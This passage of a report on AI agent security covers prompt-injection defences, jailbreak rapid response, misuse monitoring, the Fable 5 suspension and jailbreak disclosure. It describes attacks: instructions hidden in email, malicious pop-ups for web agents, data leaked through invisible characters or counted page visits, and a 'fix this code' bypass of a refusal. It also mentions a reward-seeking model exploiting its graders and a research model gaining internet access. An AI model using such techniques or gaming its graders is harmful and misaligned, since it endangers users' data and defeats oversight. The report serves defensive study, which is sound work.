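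These rules work only if the software tracks the labels correctly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a known gap in CaMeL's tracking. If the program sets a value according to what an email says, the software can sometimes still label that value as trusted. Someone also has to write the rules, and Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a company with hundreds of tools may end up with inconsistent and duplicated ones.

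### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Tallam and Miller write that CaMeL initially completed 67% of the tasks. A revised version of the original paper reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by other researchers, found a much higher cost when it tested CaMeL on 57 of the tasks with five models. The attacker rewrote its hidden instructions up to six times based on earlier successes and failures.

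| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, undefended | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

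CaMeL's protection held up because it doesn't depend on recognising suspicious wording. PIGuard, a filter that does, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, CaMeL reduced task completion by 30 points while preventing attacks that rarely worked anyway. A company might still accept that loss if one successful attack could empty a bank account.

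Much of the loss arises because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results. Other tasks can't be planned in advance at all. For example, one AgentDojo user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list posted on a web page, so the steps are unknown until the agent reads the page. Such requests are also the most dangerous for an undefended agent. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 79% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 32% when the request specified everything.

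CaMeL reduces task completion less when the planning model is stronger. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Newer designs give up some isolation to complete more tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in its comparison but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The SecureClaw system, which lets the agent choose each step after seeing the last result, completed 59 and let few attacks through. ROPE, a system from Ma and colleagues, accepts a sensitive detail such as a payee only if it can trace the detail back to the user. In their own tests with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 59.6% of tasks, and 4.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

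### When agents give each other instructions

Many products now divide work among several agents, and securing each one separately doesn't secure the whole system. Suppose the assistant has one agent that reads mail, another that sends it and a coordinator that gives them instructions, all running CaMeL. The coordinator tells the sending agent, "Send Priya this summary," and pastes in the text, which includes the stranger's hidden instructions. The sending agent treats everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its planning model reads the hidden instructions and may add a step the stranger asked for.

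Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated such an attack with GPT-5.2. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and an instruction planted in the database made it also email the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers also proved that if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results to one another, some user request will let that data change the system's plan.

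Their remedy gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the software refuses any instruction that contains material from a tool. The other carries data with its labels attached, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees that data. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the two channels. On the maintenance tasks, the second channel lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average. These were the benchmark's standard attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection, so better attacks might still succeed.

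### Simpler rules for designers

CaMeL is one of the most elaborate ways to keep untrusted text from influencing an agent's decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | A useful task it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and may not see the results | Summarising an email |
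| Plan, then execute | Text read later may not change the list of steps | Following up on whatever an email turns out to request |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Writing one account that draws on several emails |
| Dual model | The model with tools may not see untrusted text, and handles it by name only | Choosing the next tool after reading a message |
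| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | Untrusted text may not add steps to a program written in advance | Working through a to-do list found on a web page |
| Context minimisation | The model may not see the user's original words when it writes the final reply | Adapting the reply to details in the original request |

A designer can choose a pattern to suit the job. Map-reduce works well for an assistant that only has to find this month's invoices and forward them to the accounts department. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most get itself forwarded. A coding assistant loses more usefulness, because the safest version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe receives outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with no explanations or examples.

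Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on how the system works inside. It lists three abilities: reading untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. An agent may have any two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

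The assistant in the example has all three properties, since it reads a stranger's message, can open the salary file and can send email. Removing any one of them protects the file. But the rule also prevents an assistant from using private records to answer outside email while its owner is asleep, which is a large part of what people want from one. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, if an agent has no private data but reads web pages and posts on a company's public account, an attacker could make it post a false announcement.

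In the December 2025 post that compared prompt injection with SQL injection, the UK National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to use ordinary software to limit the system's actions. For example, a model that processes email from outsiders should not have access to privileged tools. Taken strictly, this excludes an assistant that reads a customer's complaint and issues the refund. The centre adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. CaMeL is more permissive than either set of advice, because it lets one system read outside mail and use powerful tools as long as different models do the two jobs.

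### Agents that work from the screen

Isolation is harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents normally look again after every click, but a planning model that isn't allowed to see the screen has to plan in advance for everything that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026) got CaMeL to do this with much longer programs, which averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

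The isolated version reportedly kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defense, and a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the isolated version completed 28%.

Most web agents today have no such isolation and depend on detectors, warnings or checks by another model. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested these defences in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They copied ten real websites and added pop-ups with harmless-looking messages, such as a request to sign in again. The pop-up's button led to a malicious download, a fake login page or a page asking for permissions, but the screen didn't show where it led. Combining six pop-ups, three destinations and ten sites gave 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent.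 One kind saw only the screen, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action before a defence intervened. The fixed attacks used the same pages against every defence. In the adaptive attacks, a language model revised the page for up to ten rounds, using information about how the defence worked but without access to the defence's parameters.

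| Defence | Screen and page list: fixed, then adaptive | Screen only: fixed, then adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which looks for visual signs of an attack | 15.9%, then 80.6% | 24.3%, then 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 70.4%, then 74.1% | 60.9%, then 88.3% |
| Examples of careful reasoning in the agent's prompt | 90.9%, then 95.2% | 36.9%, then 69.8% |
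| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0%, then 92.0% | 91.5%, then 96.1% |

Across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent. Adaptation explains only part of this success rate, since most of the defences had barely reduced the success of the fixed attacks. Several defences did stop nearly all of an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their malicious aim.

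The agents all ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the rates are weak evidence of how vulnerable leading models are. In the 2026 public competition, at most 8.5% of attempts against leading models succeeded. However, the successful pages also worked on two other open models, between 84% and 95% of the time on average.

Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD-2B on their attack pages. It stopped all the fixed attacks, but it raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screen-only agent and 77% for the other agent. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

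DeAction could block a fooled agent's actions, but it relied on the judgement of another model, which an attacker can fool too. None of the defences set fixed limits on where the agent could go or what it could download. If software had confined the browser to the site the user named, the agent couldn't have reached the fake login page, however convincing the pop-up was. Blocking downloads would have stopped the malicious files. Users couldn't give the agent tasks that need the open web, such as comparing prices across shops, but many errands involve only one site.

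### What isolation leaves open

In the example, CaMeL keeps the salary file safe, but the stranger's text still reaches the reading model. It could make the model write that a meeting has moved or that a supplier has new bank details, and Priya would have no reason to doubt the summary. Tallam and Miller describe a document that contains an instruction to forward it to an outside address. If the assistant repeats the instruction in its summary, a person may carry out an action that the software would have blocked. They suggest scanning the assistant's answers for such instructions, but this again relies on a filter that attackers can try to fool.

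An attacker can also abuse a step that the plan allows. A fooled model might hide private information in invisible characters in a reply to an outsider. A rule about recipients catches this only if the software identifies the reply as containing private data. Foerster and colleagues found a similar problem with clicks. Their programs routinely include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that looked like a notice could lead the agent to a malicious site without changing the plan. They tried two extra checks, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model, but each failed against some versions of the attack.

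Software can leak a secret without sending it directly. In Tallam and Miller's example, a program visits a web page once for each unit of a secret number, so whoever runs the page can learn the number by counting the visits.

When the rules can't settle a case, the system usually asks the user. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request a year comes from an attack. The user would see that request among about 18,000 harmless ones and would probably approve it out of habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that reviewing an email is much harder by voice than on a screen, and that even an attentive user would miss invisible characters. Tallam and Miller would let the assistant read freely, ask for a light confirmation before it changes the user's own files based on untrusted data, and require stronger approval for payments and outgoing mail. With fewer requests,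 people should be more likely to read each one, though a busy user could still approve too quickly.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If the user wants help breaking into a network, the planning model receives that request directly, and only its training or a filter can stop it. An honest user can cause the same problem by pasting text from a malicious website. Context minimisation helps in narrow cases. For example, a car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's message into a database query and discard the message before it writes a quote, so wording meant to extract a huge discount has no effect on the price.

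### Cutting off a model in training

Least privilege also applies to models under development, since they can do damage before release. In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

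Training a model without an internet connection protects outsiders from attacks like those that Anthropic's deliberately trained reward seeker made in simulations, because the model can't reach other organisations' systems, whatever its training rewards. It also can't practise on the live web, so developers who want it to learn web tasks have to build realistic copies of websites.

The model can still exploit whatever grades its work inside the closed environment, and training will strengthen that habit. The habit may remain when the company releases the model with web access and the environment no longer contains it.

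## Finding and repairing breaches after release

Attackers will probably get past even a well-protected model's safeguards at some point after release. A company can still prevent serious harm if it responds before the attackers get what they need. It has to notice the attack, confirm that the answers are dangerous, block the technique for everyone and shut the attacker out. Suppose a weapons project needs steady help from a model for two weeks. A company that completes all four steps in three days limits the project to about a fifth of that help. If the attacker needed only one answer, the company can only stop others from using the same technique.

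### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a defender can learn from a newly noticed jailbreak. They tested six published techniques, such as writing requests in cipher and gradually leading a conversation towards a forbidden subject, on GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a classifier that checked prompts. They assumed that a company could recognise a harmful answer only after sending it.

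Starting from one successful example of each attack technique, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations that kept the style but contained a different harmful request. The researchers retrained the classifier on these variations, mixed with harmless prompts. This cut the success rate of the same techniques by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simple letter-shifting cipher, by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit came from the variations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

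The retrained classifier refused few additional harmless prompts. It might refuse somewhat more in practice, because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules to block the attacks. The rules worked well on the techniques they were written for, but much less well on altered versions.

Later systems have also learned quickly. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing filters blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks unlike those in their training. Its filter detects unfamiliar kinds of prompt and learns from them. In a test of ten known attack methods, it blocked all the attacks after a median of two updates. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that detected only 3.3% of jailbreaks when it started with no preparation, and 80% after processing about 90 adversarial prompts.

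These experiments show that defenders can fix a known vulnerability quickly, but they are weaker evidence about attackers who respond to each repair. Peng and colleagues generated their test attacks in advance, and they warned that someone who knows how a company updates its filters might design attacks around that process. They also gave the defender example attacks to learn from. A real company has to find these itself, and it may never see one from someone who uses a private jailbreak sparingly.

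### Catching the attacker

In January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models were as easy to jailbreak as those of the time. They assumed that people without top expertise would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers to build a biological weapon, which would give the company many chances to catch them.

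Under their plan, the company would leave specialised biology out of its main model. People who needed it would use a separate service, which might require a passport and cost five times as much. Several different monitoring models would look for weapons work and attempted jailbreaks, and human experts would review the most suspicious queries. The company would permanently ban anyone the experts caught and refer suspected weapons work to the FBI.

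Monitoring is more likely to catch attackers who need many answers, because each query is another chance to detect them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris gave an example in which monitoring catches only 5% of harmful queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The chance of catching an attacker before they finish would be 5% if they need one answer, 40% if they need ten, 79% if they need 30 and 99.4% if they need 100.

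The plan therefore depends on how much help an attacker needs. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubted that a few very good answers would help much with a biological weapon, but acknowledged that others might disagree. Peng and colleagues concluded that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm. These figures also assume that the monitors' mistakes are independent. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted varied monitors, so that one way of disguising a query would be less likely to get past them all, and proposed testing them with skilled attackers who try to send about 50 different weapons queries without getting caught.

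Bans also have to be hard to get around. In the example, an attacker who sends 100 harmful queries sets off about five alarms on average, and could easily replace five banned accounts if each needed only an email address. The passport check is meant to prevent this.

Even with reliable identity checks, the plan could fail if there were many attackers. If 200 groups each had a 0.6% chance of finishing undetected, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested that a company with more than three open investigations should either close the service or greatly strengthen its monitoring.

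Cybercrime leaves more room for error, because AI mostly adds to it by making hackers' work cheaper. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that a company could keep the damage below $100 million if it let no more than 100,000 criminal queries through. But the company could not easily move hacking skills to a separate service, since the main model needs them for ordinary programming, and it might not be able to require a passport from every customer.

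Companies do catch some attackers after releasing a model. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage operation that had manipulated Claude Code, its coding agent, into trying to break into targets around the world with little human help. The operation was already under way, so Anthropic limited it but didn't prevent it. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report on other operations that the company had disrupted over eight months. Such reports cover only the attackers a company noticed, so we can't learn from them what share it missed.

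None of this works for open-weight models. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore thought developers should not openly release models that make biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until society has strong defences against such weapons.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few vetted organisations for defensive security work.

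Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Security expert Katie Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's request, without pay, and described it to The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 refused to do a security review of deliberately insecure code but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code", and they then carried out some further steps by hand. The model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

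On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) traces the government's action to that conversation. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

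The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not do so, and at 5:21 pm it received an export control directive from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had suspended both models for everyone. CNAS notes that the United States had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before.

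Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and about what had happened before the directive. White House adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, Tom's Hardware reported. Officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the 90-minute warning was the first sign of the government's concern.

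Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, companies would have to stop releasing new ones.

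Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the outputs. The company found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Security experts had already said in an open letter reported by Fortune (2026) that several existing models could review code in much the same way. Moussouris thought Fable 5 had done what it was supposed to do for defenders.

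This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers little they couldn't already get. It is weaker evidence about what the same request might have produced from harder code, where Fable 5 could have found flaws that other models would miss. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such abilities, but it had a strong interest in that conclusion. The blogger Zvi argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak, but still thought Anthropic should have complied and taken Fable 5 down.

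Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, altered versions of an attack were harder to block than the reported one, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier stops them.

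The government let about 100 organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after nearly 19 days offline. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

The suspension also affected those who used the models to defend their own systems, including the US National Security Agency, which was using Mythos. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that uncertainty about the directive influenced other companies' plans. After talks with officials, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners.

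### Two ways to rate a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CNAS had proposed a different scale while Fable 5 was still offline.

| What the scale considers | Anthropic and partners | CNAS |
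|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain: help beyond the tools already available | Unlocks: how dangerous the information or behaviour is, and whether it was already available |
| How widely the jailbreak works | Breadth: the number of different targets and tasks | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or many in several fields |
| How long the model keeps helping | No separate measure | Depth: one exchange, a conversation, or a long task with tools |
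| How easily others can use it | Ease of weaponisation, and discoverability | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

On Anthropic's scale, the four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

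The disagreement about the Amazon finding's severity is almost entirely about capability gain. If Anthropic's tests are right, the finding is CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. If officials were right that the bypass offered even a modest new capability, the two measures of how easily others can use it would also have counted, and could have raised the level considerably. The finding would have scored highly on both, since the key request is three words long and soon appeared in the press.

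Anthropic measures that gain against the tools available at the time. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe and widespread software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Scoring a jailbreak as less severe when other models already give the same help makes sense for measuring how much that jailbreak adds to the danger, but it could hide a weakness that many models share. If attackers can get the same dangerous help from five companies' models, each company could give its own jailbreak a low score by pointing to the other four. The bounty programme behind 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* instead counts a jailbreak as more severe when it affects more models and vendors.

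CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on several companies' models, which should reveal shared weaknesses. The government would then match its response to the risk, from a simple repair to identity checks or withdrawing the model. By CNAS's depth measure, the UK AI Security Institute's attack on Fable 5 was more serious than the Amazon finding, which involved a request to fix some code. The institute had jailbroken the model for single exchanges within hours, then extended the attack to long tasks with tools within days.

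### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A company can repair a jailbreak sooner if the people who find it have somewhere to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that these people often don't. Their article, published in August, cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

At that time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both ran bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and required participants to apply and sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement prohibited participants from disclosing any jailbreak without the company's consent, even one that had been fixed. A researcher whose jailbreak also worked on another company's model might not be free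 to warn that company.

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta offered less, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. He included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

Companies also graded the reports themselves, often by criteria they did not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies advertising their resistance to attack have a reason to play down successful attacks. They also suggest that some companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help people sue them. That would explain some of the silence, but they offer no direct evidence of this motive in any particular case.

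Google gave a different reason for excluding jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and directed people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave replied that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as in the experiment by Peng and colleagues. Who is right depends on whether the repair involves a separate filter or the main model, which takes much longer to retrain. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an older report that patches for machine learning systems are often costly and only partly effective. Even so, slow repair is a poor reason to refuse reports, because a company that knows about a jailbreak can at least watch for people using it.

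Publishing a working jailbreak before the company repairs it would help attackers, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They would let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected companies. Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already came close to this. Anyone could report without a secrecy agreement, tell other companies and publish once they had agreed the timing with Anthropic, although the programme paid nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the June suspension, and want the same rules for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons.

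One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports of breaches all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After giving the companies time for repairs, it would help researchers publish their findings, pay them from a fund provided by the companies, and release statistics on how long repairs took. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

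CNAS proposes giving much of this work to government agencies, which could test jailbreaks against classified knowledge of real threats. But companies might hesitate to report weaknesses to a government that could respond by withdrawing their models. An independent clearinghouse would reduce that worry only if it had clear rules about what it told governments and when.

FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, already does a small part of this work. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that they required different information and used incompatible categories. Filling in the forms to warn a dozen organisations might take a day or more. FLARE-AI lets a person write one report, with as few as six required answers, and choose who should get it. When it launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had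 agreed to receive reports directly.

### Changes since August 2026

Anthropic has since tried to reduce the burden of monitoring and false alarms on its customers. When it launched Fable 5, it required 30 days of data retention to investigate jailbreaks. In September it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This should better protect business customers' privacy, but it probably leaves investigators with less data to study after an attack.

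In October, Anthropic let more vetted security professionals use its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Like the passport check that Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed, vetting lets a company identify its users and allow legitimate work that it would otherwise have to block.

In November Anthropic also shortened the usual period before it discloses flaws that it finds in other organisations' software, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The new deadlines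 don't apply to jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models, although attackers can use AI to rediscover those too.
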